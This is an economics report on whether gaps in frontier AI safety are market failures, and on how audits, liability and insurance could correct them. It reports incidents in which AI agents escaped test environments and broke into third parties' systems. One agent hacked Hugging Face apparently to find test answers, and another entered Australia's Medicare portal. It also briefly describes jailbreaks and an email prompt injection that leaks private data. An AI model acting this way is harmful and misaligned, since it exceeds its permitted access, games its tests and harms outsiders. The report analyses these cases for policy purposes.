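# Market failures in frontier AI safety: how audits could identify them and which targeted rules could correct them

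## Market failure, frontier AI and audits: the basic ideas

In economics, a market failure is a situation in which the free choices of buyers and sellers leave society worse off than a feasible alternative would. Governments have long used the idea to decide when pollution or financial markets need rules. It now applies to artificial intelligence because a few companies build the most capable systems and largely decide for themselves how much to spend on making them safe, while much of the harm from a bad decision could fall on people who neither bought nor sold the systems. A rule may correct this problem, but rules have drawbacks too, and the right one depends on why safety is lacking. Audits, in which independent examiners inspect a company's private systems and records, are one way to find out.

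### The developers and their decisions

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Its definition of developers includes companies that train such models from scratch or substantially extend an existing one, but excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. The group changes as companies catch up or fall behind. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a regulatory threshold that would cover Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

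These companies make safety decisions well before a product reaches anyone. They first decide which data to train a model on, how much computing power to use, and when to stop and test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. It also cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Once a model exists, staff may use it internally for months, and the systems that developers keep in-house are more capable than those they sell. Developers also decide when to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the chance or size of harm. They may also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained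 model, but they cannot recall them afterwards. Throughout this process, developers must decide how well to protect the weights from theft and how much money, staff and computing power to give to safety research.

### Four kinds of market failure

The *Economic Report of the President* (2009) describes a market failure as an outcome that is "inefficient from society's point of view". An outcome is inefficient in this sense if some feasible change would bring gains large enough for the winners to compensate the losers and still be better off. The outcome should therefore be compared with a realistic alternative, which has its own costs, rather than with perfect safety.

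**Externality.** An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't include it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) gives the example of a factory whose smoke harms people living downwind, a harm the factory does not consider when deciding how much to produce. A recent AI case has the same structure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and, without authorization, entered the systems of third parties who had no part in the tests.

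Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs a developer $10 million and reduces expected losses by $4 million for the developer and $20 million for everyone else. The developer will decline it because it would save the developer less than it costs, even though the total benefit of $24 million exceeds the cost. More generally, if a safeguard costs *c*, saves the developer *p* and saves everyone else *e*, the externality blocks a worthwhile safeguard when *p* < *c* < *p* + *e*. If *c* exceeds *p* + *e*, the safeguard is not worth having, and its absence is not a market failure.

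Many harms to others are not externalities under this definition. EPA excludes the risk a worker knowingly accepts in return for higher pay, and the loss to a bidder who is outbid at an auction. By the same reasoning, a developer's loss of customers to a better model is not an externality.

**Information asymmetry** means that one party to a decision knows something important that the other cannot check. The standard example is the used-car market, which the economist George Akerlof analyzed in 1970. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will offer only an average price. Owners of sound cars then keep them, so the average quality on sale falls, and the price falls with it. In AI, the developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, while a hospital or bank choosing between two models mostly does not.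 Brundage and colleagues expect a similar spiral, because careful developers bear the cost of their care while less careful ones can make the same claims for less money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that audits and certificates are valuable to buyers because they are expensive to fake.

Information is asymmetric when one party knows something that another doesn't. If a developer knows as little about a danger as its customers do, the problem is a gap in scientific knowledge, which the developer can't close by disclosing more. Bengio and colleagues distinguish information asymmetries from such gaps, but they also list asymmetries separately from market failures. This report follows the EPA and the usual practice in economics in counting asymmetric information as a cause of market failure.

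A **public good** is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using. A street lamp lights the road for every passer-by, whether or not they paid, so each resident has a reason to let someone else buy it. A published method for making models refuse dangerous requests is similar, because every rival can copy it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists this problem among the distortions in the frontier AI industry, since safety research has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to firms that did not pay. The paper also lists the industry's shared reputation. One AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, could damage every developer, including the careful ones. The case for treating safety research as a public good is weaker when a company can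 keep the research secret and use it to sell its own products, since it then collects more of the return.

**In a race, each firm's best move can leave all of them worse off.** *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies this logic to AI developers, who can either slow down to test thoroughly or accelerate. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both take their time and 2 if both rush, while a developer who rushes alone earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each developer earns more by rushing, whether its rival is careful (4 rather than 3) or also rushes (2 rather than 1). Both therefore rush and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3.

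That example depends on the order of the payoffs. *The Tragedy of Productivity* infers this order from network effects, data advantages and the concentration of talent, all of which favor whoever arrives first. If customers punished a hasty release severely enough that rushing alone earned only 2.5, a developer would prefer to be careful as long as it trusted its rivals to be careful too, and a credible mutual promise might be enough to keep them all careful. The case for calling the result a market failure also depends on what the firms give up. Competition routinely makes companies work harder than they would like, and buyers benefit. The case is strongest when firms give up safety and some of the harm falls on people outside the market.

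### What makes an examination an audit

An audit is an independent examination of a developer's safety claims and practices that draws on non-public information. More common kinds of evidence about AI safety usually either lack independence or rely only on public information.

| Kind of evidence | Who examines | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own tests | The developer's staff | Potentially everything | The examiner's employer wants to release the product |
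| Outside test of a public product | Independent researchers | What an ordinary user sees | Internal models, records and security stay out of reach |
| Published disclosure | Readers of the developer's account | What the developer chooses, or the law obliges it, to publish | Readers cannot check the account |
| Audit | Independent examiners | Non-public systems, documents and staff | Cost, and dependence on the access granted |

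Companies often have the most information when they test their own models, but Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Outside testers don't face that pressure, but as of December 2025 most could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any paying customer can.

Published disclosure includes system cards, in which developers describe a model's behavior and risks, and it can be compulsory. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they can be fined for breaking their published commitments. But a duty to publish doesn't by itself require developers to let anyone check what they publish.

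Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, sometimes with deeper access than the public gets, and found problems that the developers then fixed. Whether this testing counts as an audit depends on how much access the testers had and whether they examined the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues conclude that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at the lowest assurance level. An assurance level expresses how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The distinction between audits and other evaluations also matters when companies make promises. The six companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026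 agreed to engage an external "auditor or evaluator", and an evaluator might see very little.

Audits appeal to regulators mainly because they can give access to a company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. An outside test might reveal that a precaution is missing, but minutes and budgets are more likely to show why.

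### Targeted and general rules

A targeted regulation is a rule limited to the developers, decisions and risks for which someone has shown a market failure. For example, a law requiring developers of the most capable models to protect their weights against theft would be targeted if there was evidence that they do too little to protect them, whereas a law requiring every business that uses AI to file an annual safety report would be general.

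People in the policy debate often use "targeted" more loosely. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024) argued for "surgical, careful regulation" on the grounds that dangerous capabilities were growing. US Representative Scott Franklin, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with colleagues in July 2026, called the bill targeted because it covers only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Covering few companies keeps costs down, but a rule that applies to only five firms can still impose duties that correct no market failure, so the number of firms covered is at most part of the test.

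### The 2023 case for targeted rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early argument for such rules. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and gave three reasons why they might need targeted regulation.

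Their "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills sometimes jump (the authors acknowledge that this is disputed), and nobody can test for every possible task. Users kept discovering abilities after release, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step.

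The "deployment safety problem" concerns models already in use. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find ways around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out its owner's private data. Whether a use is harmful often depends on context that the developer never sees. For example, a model that writes persuasively can help both an advertiser and a propagandist.

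The term "proliferation problem" refers to capabilities spreading quickly, through open publication, imitation or theft, to people whom no regulator can reach. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

One way to tell which of these problems are market failures is to imagine a developer that pays for every harm its models cause, hides nothing and has no rivals. That developer still could not predict every new ability, and clever users would still defeat some of its safeguards, so unexpected capabilities and deployment safety are technical difficulties at root. Bengio and colleagues likewise place unpredictable behavior and unreliable safeguards under gaps in scientific understanding. Proliferation, by contrast, is partly an externality. Models are easy to copy whatever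 the incentives, but a developer that had to pay for the misuse of stolen or published weights would guard them harder and think longer before publishing them.

The technical difficulties still matter to the economic argument because they make safety expensive and leave a developer with the choice of holding back a model it cannot make safe. The imagined developer would often wait. If real developers do not, the reason may be an externality, a race, or an honest judgment that the risk is small, and we cannot tell which from the technical difficulty alone. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough, but they mentioned externalities only briefly and did not work out why companies would do too little. The question has become more pressing since. They wrote that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have such dangerous capabilities, but in 2025 several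 developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

Anyone deciding whether to regulate therefore has to answer several questions in order. The first step is a test that separates a market failure from a technical difficulty, a mistake, or a precaution that costs more than it is worth. The next is to identify which failures may be present, since harm to outsiders, hidden information, a race and undersupplied research each leave different signs in a company's conduct. Auditors can then look for those signs, and someone has to interpret their findings alongside the assessments already public. The choice of rule comes after that because, as EPA observes, the underlying failure often suggests the remedy. The last question, and perhaps the most awkward, is when to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma":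 a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed.

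## What must be shown before a safety gap counts as a market failure

A safety gap is a precaution that an audit or incident shows to be missing or weak, whatever the reason. It counts as a market failure only if the benefits of closing it would exceed the costs, and if the company's incentives or its customers' information explains why it stays open.

### The test, with an example

Someone judging a safety gap can work through six steps:

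1. Name the missing safeguard precisely enough to put a price on it.
2. Compare its cost with the harm it would prevent for everyone, the firm included.
3. Compare the same cost with the harm it would prevent for the firm alone.
4. If the safeguard is worth buying for society but not for the firm, find out why.
5. Check whether liability, insurance, customers or reputation already close the difference.
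6. Ask whether a rule would do better than leaving things alone.

Suppose a developer sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a customer's computer systems with little supervision. An audit finds that the developer does not monitor the agents once they are at work (step 1). Monitoring them around the clock would cost $60 million a year. It would cut the yearly chance that an agent disables a payments network, causing $20 billion of damage, from 1.0% to 0.4%. These figures are invented.

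The reduction of 0.6 percentage points is worth 0.006 × $20 billion, or $120 million a year, to society (step 2). That is twice the safeguard's $60 million cost, so the safeguard is worth having. But the developer would bear only 15% of the damage, mostly in refunds and lost sales. Monitoring would therefore save it only $18 million a year (step 3), so it declines to buy the safeguard. The developer would buy it only if it bore at least half of the damage.

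The two figures differ because outsiders bear the other 85% (step 4). In another case the cause might be hidden information or a race. When the cause is an externality, the analyst should also explain why the outsiders don't pay for the monitoring themselves. They gain $102 million a year from it, and the developer needs only $42 million more to make it worthwhile. If ten million account holders gave $5 each, the developer could install the monitoring and everyone would be better off. But the account holders would have to find one another, agree on who pays and check that the developer kept its promise. Economists call such obstacles transaction costs, and EPA (2017) tells its analysts to explore why they are high. If the only people at risk were three large banks, they could probably write the monitoring into their contracts, and the government would not need to intervene.

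The estimate that the developer bears 15% of the damage may also be too low (step 5). If lawsuits would make it pay for another 20%, its saving from the safeguard rises to $42 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. If customers would also pay $20 million a year more for monitored agents, the total reaches $62 million and the developer buys the safeguard without a rule. Insurance can reduce the developer's incentive. If an insurer pays the claims and charges the same premium with or without monitoring, the developer saves nothing by avoiding lawsuits.

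If nothing of this kind closes the difference, a rule that requires monitoring would bring a net gain of $60 million a year, minus the cost of running the rule, say $10 million (step 6). Now suppose the rule also covers four other developers whose agents rarely touch payments networks, so that monitoring costs each of them $60 million a year and prevents only $20 million of harm. Monitoring those four causes a net loss of $160 million a year, which is more than the gain from the first developer, so the rule as a whole does more harm than good. If the first developer was going to install monitoring next year anyway, the rule brings only one year's benefit there.

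### Four reasons for a gap that are not market failures

The same monitoring could be missing for quite different reasons. The table below alters the example to show them.

| Why monitoring is missing | What the example looks like | Would the developer buy it if it bore the whole loss? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality | The developer bears 15% of the loss | Yes: it would save $120 million for $60 million | Making the developer bear more of the loss, or requiring monitoring |
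| Ignorance | Nobody knows that the agents can disable a payments network | No | Research, or a warning from whoever finds out |
| Mistake | The developer bears 60% and would save $72 million, but its finance team misplaced a decimal point | Yes, once it corrects the error | Pointing out the error |
| Not worth the cost | Monitoring costs $150 million | No | Nothing: the gap should stay |
| Disagreement about probabilities | The developer thinks monitoring would cut the chance by 0.2 points, which is worth $40 million to everyone together | No, on its own estimate | Better evidence about the probability |

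The third column returns to the imagined developer that pays for every harm. A "no" there means that an externality cannot be the whole explanation. A mistake is easier to deal with than an externality because it costs the developer money, which gives the developer a reason to fix it. If the gap remains long after somebody has pointed out the error, it probably wasn't a mistake.

Disagreements about risk are harder to settle. The developer's engineers may know more about the agents than a regulator does, but they may also have a reason to prefer a low estimate. A regulator can check whether the company acts on the same estimate when its own property is at stake. If it monitors the agents that run its own payroll but tells customers that monitoring is pointless, it probably doesn't believe its estimate.

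Ignorance matters most for the choice of policy, because the usual remedy for an externality does little about it. A tax on harm, or a duty to pay for it, works by making the company weigh that payment against the cost of prevention. If nobody knows that agents can disable a payments network, the developer puts the chance at zero and expects to pay nothing, whatever its share of the $20 billion would be, so it still sees no reason to buy monitoring. The government can't set the right tax either, since it doesn't know about the danger. It could tax something broader, such as computing power, but the developer might then train fewer models and still leave its agents unmonitored. Research could uncover the danger, which would give the developer a risk to weigh against the cost of monitoring. If somebody already knows, such as an intelligence agency that has watched hackers attempt the attack,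 passing on a warning costs less than research.

Ignorance and externalities can overlap. A developer that must pay for accidents of every kind has a reason to look for unknown dangers, while one that pays for few of them may prefer not to look. Applying the six steps to the research itself is the way to find out whether this happened. The main questions are what the investigation would have cost and whether the developer would have gained enough from it to pay. If most of the benefit would have gone to outsiders or rivals, the ignorance is the product of a market failure. The remedy is still to get the research done, but the case for public money or a testing requirement is then much stronger.

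### What governments ask of their own agencies

US federal agencies have had to make a similar case for decades. Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, tells an agency to identify the problem it wants to solve and assess its significance. As Dudley (2023) points out in *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility*, the problem includes, where applicable, "the failures of private markets or public institutions". The agency must then assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, including those that are hard to quantify. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the result. It classes a rule as economically significant if, among other things, the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The monitoring rule would probably qualify, since its benefits come to $120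 million.

OMB's guide to the analysis is *Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003). In this tradition, market failure is the main ground for a rule but not the only one. When OMB circulated a draft of the 2003 guidelines, the Cato Institute complained that agencies would no longer have to explain which market failure they meant to remedy, because the draft also let them justify rules by aims such as privacy and distributional fairness. An agency could therefore defend an AI rule on other grounds, but it would have to state them.

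The order is still in force in 2026, and OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule that arrived for review on August 20. Agencies that used to be independent of the White House must now submit their drafts too, according to OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the replacement and bring back the 2003 version. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. This requirement is unrelated to market failure, so a rule that passed all six steps could still stall while an agency looked for ten others to drop. However, the order exempts rules related to national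 security, which might include some AI rules.

Another recent change affects step 2. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing smog and fine particles. *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026) describes this as dropping one whole side of the equation. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Mondaq, 2026) reports EPA's reason, which was that the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than they deserved. An official could easily make the same argument about AI accidents, since estimates of them are much less certain than estimates of asthma attacks. The analysis would then give the developer's costs in dollars but describe the public's losses only in words, making it very hard to show that any safeguard is worth its cost. Publishing a range of dollar estimates would be a better response to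 the uncertainty.

Executive orders bind agencies, but Congress and state legislatures can pass an AI law without any such analysis.

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Treasury's Green Book, a guide to appraising public policy. Its 2022 edition treats market failure as one possible rationale for intervention, alongside distributional aims, and instructs officials to compare each option with business as usual.

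### How much prevention is worth

When an accident could kill people, step 2 requires a value for the lives saved. US agencies use about $10 million per life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The newsletter Platypus Economics applies this value to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, far more than the airbags cost.

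Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same approach to the most extreme AI risk, human extinction. Jones is a Stanford economist who has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic. His baseline assumes a 1% chance that AI causes extinction at the end of ten years, and it gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

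The number is large because lives are worth much more than a year's income. Jones values the remaining life of an average American in ten years' time, after discounting, at about 120 times annual consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.005 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Multiplying this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10) gives 3, so the first dollar of prevention buys roughly $3 of benefit. If the product falls below 1, society should spend nothing. That happens if the risk of extinction is 0.1% rather than 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

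Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the other main assumptions over similar ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The ranges are guesses, so these percentages aren't strict probabilities, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number. But the case for substantial spending doesn't depend on counting the welfare of people not yet born. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

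Jones's estimate is a useful benchmark for step 2 but hardly helps with the later steps. In his model, a single representative person both pays for prevention and benefits from it, so there is no third party to harm. His closing remark that AI companies' actions involve "huge externalities" is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model. Even if the ideal budget is large, a particular safeguard may not be worth buying. Jones also takes the development of AI as given, so he leaves out the harm from delay. If a safeguard postpones a model that would have cured diseases, the lost cures should count against it.

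His figures help answer the objection that extinction is not an externality because the developers would die too. By his estimate, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. A company with 5,000 staff would then spend up to $500 million to protect them from that risk, while the country's 340 million people would spend up to $34 trillion. If a safeguard that removed the whole risk cost $10 billion, it would be well worth buying for the country but not for the company, so there would still be an externality. If it cost $100 million, however, the company could justify buying it to protect its own staff. An externality could not then explain why the safeguard was missing, and we should suspect ignorance, disagreement about the risk, or a belief that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway.

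### What skeptics ask for, and harms without a track record

Skeptics of AI regulation want a market failure shown before anyone discusses rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the fullest version of this demand in *Rules for Robots*. It wants both legislators and agencies to identify a market or government failure, prove that it is real and that it is severe or systemic rather than anecdotal, and explain its cause with supporting evidence. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, similarly expects an agency to show a "significant, systemic market failure or other problem". These demands come partly from distrust of regulators. Dudley warns that special interests can drive rules, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute expects licenses for AI products to shut out small firms.

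The demand for a cause is sound, and step 4 also requires one. But "severe or systemic" is a problem if it means that the accidents must already have happened. Suppose five developers each have a 1.0% yearly chance of the $20 billion accident. The chance that none of them has one in ten years is about 61%. If all five install monitoring and the yearly chance for each falls to 0.4%, the chance of ten years without an accident rises to about 82%. A decade without one is therefore likely either way, and would be weak evidence of whether the developers had been careful or lucky.

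Much of the case for a market failure can be proved without an accident. Existing contracts, insurance policies and court rulings show what share of a loss a developer would bear. If several developers with similar incentives have the same gap, that is evidence of a systemic problem. The probability of an accident is harder to establish. Analysts can estimate it from smaller events, as nuclear engineers do, by asking how often agents exceed their permissions, how often anyone notices and how often the damage spreads. These events may depend on one another, and the final estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

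The skeptics have a fair point that someone who is free to choose the probability of disaster can justify almost anything. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that nearly any cost can look worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity, and suggests comparing safeguards by how much risk each removes per dollar. That comparison helps to choose among safeguards but doesn't show whether even the best one is worth its cost. The institute also warns that restraining careful developers could give reckless ones the lead. Yet it concedes that society may get only one chance to deal with an existential risk, and that extreme measures sometimes make sense. The dispute is mostly over what counts as proof that a danger is large.

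A break-even calculation can settle some of these disputes without an exact probability. In the example, monitoring is worth its cost to society if it cuts the yearly chance of the accident by more than 0.3 percentage points. If credible estimates of the reduction range from 0.5 to 2 points, the safeguard passes step 2 whichever estimate is right. If they range from 0.05 to 2 points, it doesn't clearly pass, and spending money to narrow the range may do more good than a rule.

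## Harm to outsiders, and how far liability and insurance correct it

In the monitoring example, the developer turned down a $60 million safeguard because most of the damage would have fallen on other people. Real developers are most likely to face this incentive when the people they harm are not their customers. A customer who suffers from a bad model can demand a refund, switch to a rival or pay less next year, so the developer loses money even if nobody goes to court. A bystander can't do any of these things, so the developer gains nothing by preventing the bystander's loss unless a lawsuit, a regulator or bad publicity makes it pay.

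The usual remedy is a tort lawsuit, in which people claim compensation from whoever injured them. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Liability insurance can weaken that incentive because the insurer pays the claim, but the insurer may also demand precautions. How well liability and insurance work for frontier AI became a practical question in 2026, when developers' own agents broke into other people's systems.

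### What happened in 2026, and who paid

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the test's answers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* that the attack lasted about four and a half days and also reached accounts on four other services. The only customer content the agent opened at Hugging Face was a set of solutions to hacking tests.

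Hugging Face bore much of the cost. Its staff contained the intrusion and reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. According to The Media Line's *OpenAI Goes Rogue in ‘Unprecedented’ Attack, Hacks Startup During Testing*, they had to use a Chinese model for the analysis because the leading American models' safeguards stopped them from examining the attacker's credentials. OpenAI paid for its own repairs, shut down the prototype and, according to BGR's *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*, accepted slower research in return for tighter controls. Neither Thubron nor The Media Line mentions any payment to Hugging Face. BGR reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face announced it, but OpenAI told The Media Line that its own security team had noticed something odd during the incident.

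The Australian case did less damage but took much longer to come to light. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still had to set up a taskforce, start a forensic investigation and arrange to move the portal's data to a newer platform. OpenAI paid for its own review of past agent activity and offered the government a briefing and supporting evidence.

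Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 and emailed the Australian agency on September 10. The email went to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency took another day and a half to notice it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had missed the breach and that the prime minister said investigators would ask why. As a result, the agency did not know for almost three months that it had grounds for complaint.

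In Anthropic's four incidents, too, the owners of the systems had to deal with intrusions without having bought anything or agreed to any risk.

These are unusually clear externalities, because there was no sale and no criminal or careless customer to share the blame. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security expert Alan Woodward rejects the word "rogue" because the agent was carrying out the task it had. The developers still faced some consequences. The Hugging Face breach prompted a bill in Congress that would let officials slow or shut down dangerous models, and the Medicare breach strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The prospect of stricter laws gives developers some reason to be careful even if no victim sues.

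### When lawsuits are not enough

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better. Lawsuits do worse under these conditions:

- A public authority knows more about the danger than the firm does. A security agency, for example, may know about weak points in a power grid that it can't discuss openly.
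- The firm can't pay for all the harm. Once a loss exceeds everything the firm owns, a larger loss costs it nothing more. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.
- The firm may escape suit. Victims may never learn who harmed them, as could easily have happened in Australia.
- Lawsuits cost too much to run. If a million people each lose $50, the lawyers and expert witnesses may cost more than the compensation is worth.

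Knowledge and cost can also favor lawsuits over regulation. A developer usually understands its own models better than any official does, and courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year.

The problems of payment and escape fit into one formula, which comes from Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983):

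expected liability = *p* × *q* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *q* is the chance that a court then holds the firm liable, *L* is the loss and *A* is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of *L* and *A*. The firm weighs the cost of care against its expected liability, whereas society would like it to weigh that cost against the full expected harm, *p* × *L*.

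Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has assets of $50 billion, a 1% chance each year of causing an accident, and an 80% chance of being held liable if it does.

| | $10 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Most the developer could pay | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected liability per year | $80 million | $400 million |
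| Liability as a share of harm | 80% | 4% |

The larger accident is 100 times worse, but the developer's expected bill is only five times higher. A safeguard that halved the chance of the trillion-dollar accident would be worth $5 billion a year to society and $200 million to the developer. If it cost more than $200 million a year but less than $5 billion, society would gain from it, but the developer would not buy it.

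How far a firm's spending on care falls below the ideal depends on how much that spending reduces the chance of an accident. Suppose that doubling the spending halves the chance, so that *p* = *k*/*x*, where *x* is the spending and *k* is a constant. The total cost of care and accidents is then *x* + *kL*/*x*, which is lowest when *x* is the square root of *kL*. The firm does the same calculation with *q* × min(*L*, *A*) in place of *L*, so the ratio of its spending to the ideal amount is the square root of the share in the last row of the table.

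For the $10 billion loss, that fraction is 89%. Accidents happen about 12% more often than they should, but the firm also spends less on care, so the total cost to society is less than 1% above the minimum. For the $1 trillion loss, the fraction is 20%. Accidents happen five times as often as they should, and the total cost is 2.6 times the minimum. If the firm can pay, courts that miss one case in five do nearly as well as perfect ones. A different relationship between spending and safety would change these numbers, but the contrast between the two losses would remain.

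Courts could make up for the missed cases by awarding 25% more in the others, since 80% of $12.5 billion is $10 billion. Larger awards would not work for the trillion-dollar loss, because a $50 billion award would already take everything the developer has.

However, bankruptcy may cost the owners more than the company's present assets, because they also lose all the profits they expected to make later. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, makes this point in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, drawing on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. If investors value the developer at $300 billion, putting that figure in place of *A* raises the share from 4% to 24%. But wanting to avoid bankruptcy can also make a firm less careful if it fears running out of money more than being sued. Trout thinks AI startups are mostly in that position, since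 they lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth.

### The case for leaving it to the courts

In Shavell's model, liability alone gives the best possible result if victims are certain to sue and the firm can pay in full, because each firm then chooses precautions that suit its own risks. A regulator that can't tell the firms apart must set one standard for all, which will be too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Trout cites a 1980 paper by the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky as an example of simple models in which liability leads even competing firms to take enough care to avoid harming outsiders. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for using tort law even against catastrophic AI risks.

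The 2026 incidents give this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what their agents had done, so if Hugging Face or the Australian government sued, it would not have to prove whose agent was responsible. Both developers are also large companies facing small losses. A court could consider whether the victim had been careless. The Medicare portal was an outdated system, and a rule that made developers pay for everything would give owners of such systems less reason to replace them. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the Australian taskforce is considering both whether a crime occurred and whether existing law suits AI agents. Some of the law may need updating, but a country could do that without creating a safety regulator.

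But the argument depends on someone discovering the harm. In Australia the victim found out only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. If such reports regularly led to large bills, developers would have a reason to search less carefully. For lawsuits to work, developers may therefore need a duty to report even small accidents.

The case is much weaker for catastrophes, mainly because of the limit on what a firm can pay, which Weil also treats as the central problem. Governments add to the problem because they can't credibly promise to let an industry fail if it is vital to the economy or national security, so developers may expect the public to cover part of a disaster. The legal standard is another weakness. Many claims require the victim to show negligence, and Trout notes that in practice courts tend to compare a firm's conduct with what the rest of its industry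 does. If no developer monitors its agents, failing to do so may not count as negligence, however cheap the monitoring would have been.

Shavell concludes that lawsuits and rules usually work best together. If firms expect to pay for much of the harm they cause but not all of it, the law should set a minimum standard and let lawsuits push the riskier firms above it. The minimum can then be lower than it would need to be without lawsuits. If firms expect to pay for very little of the harm, the law has to rely on rules alone. For frontier AI, that suggests using lawsuits for accidents on the scale of those in 2026 and rules for losses that would bankrupt a developer.

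### What insurers could add

Insurance can weaken a firm's reason to take care, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by leaving the firm to bear part of each loss, inspecting its business, and charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insured firms cause less harm than they would without insurance.

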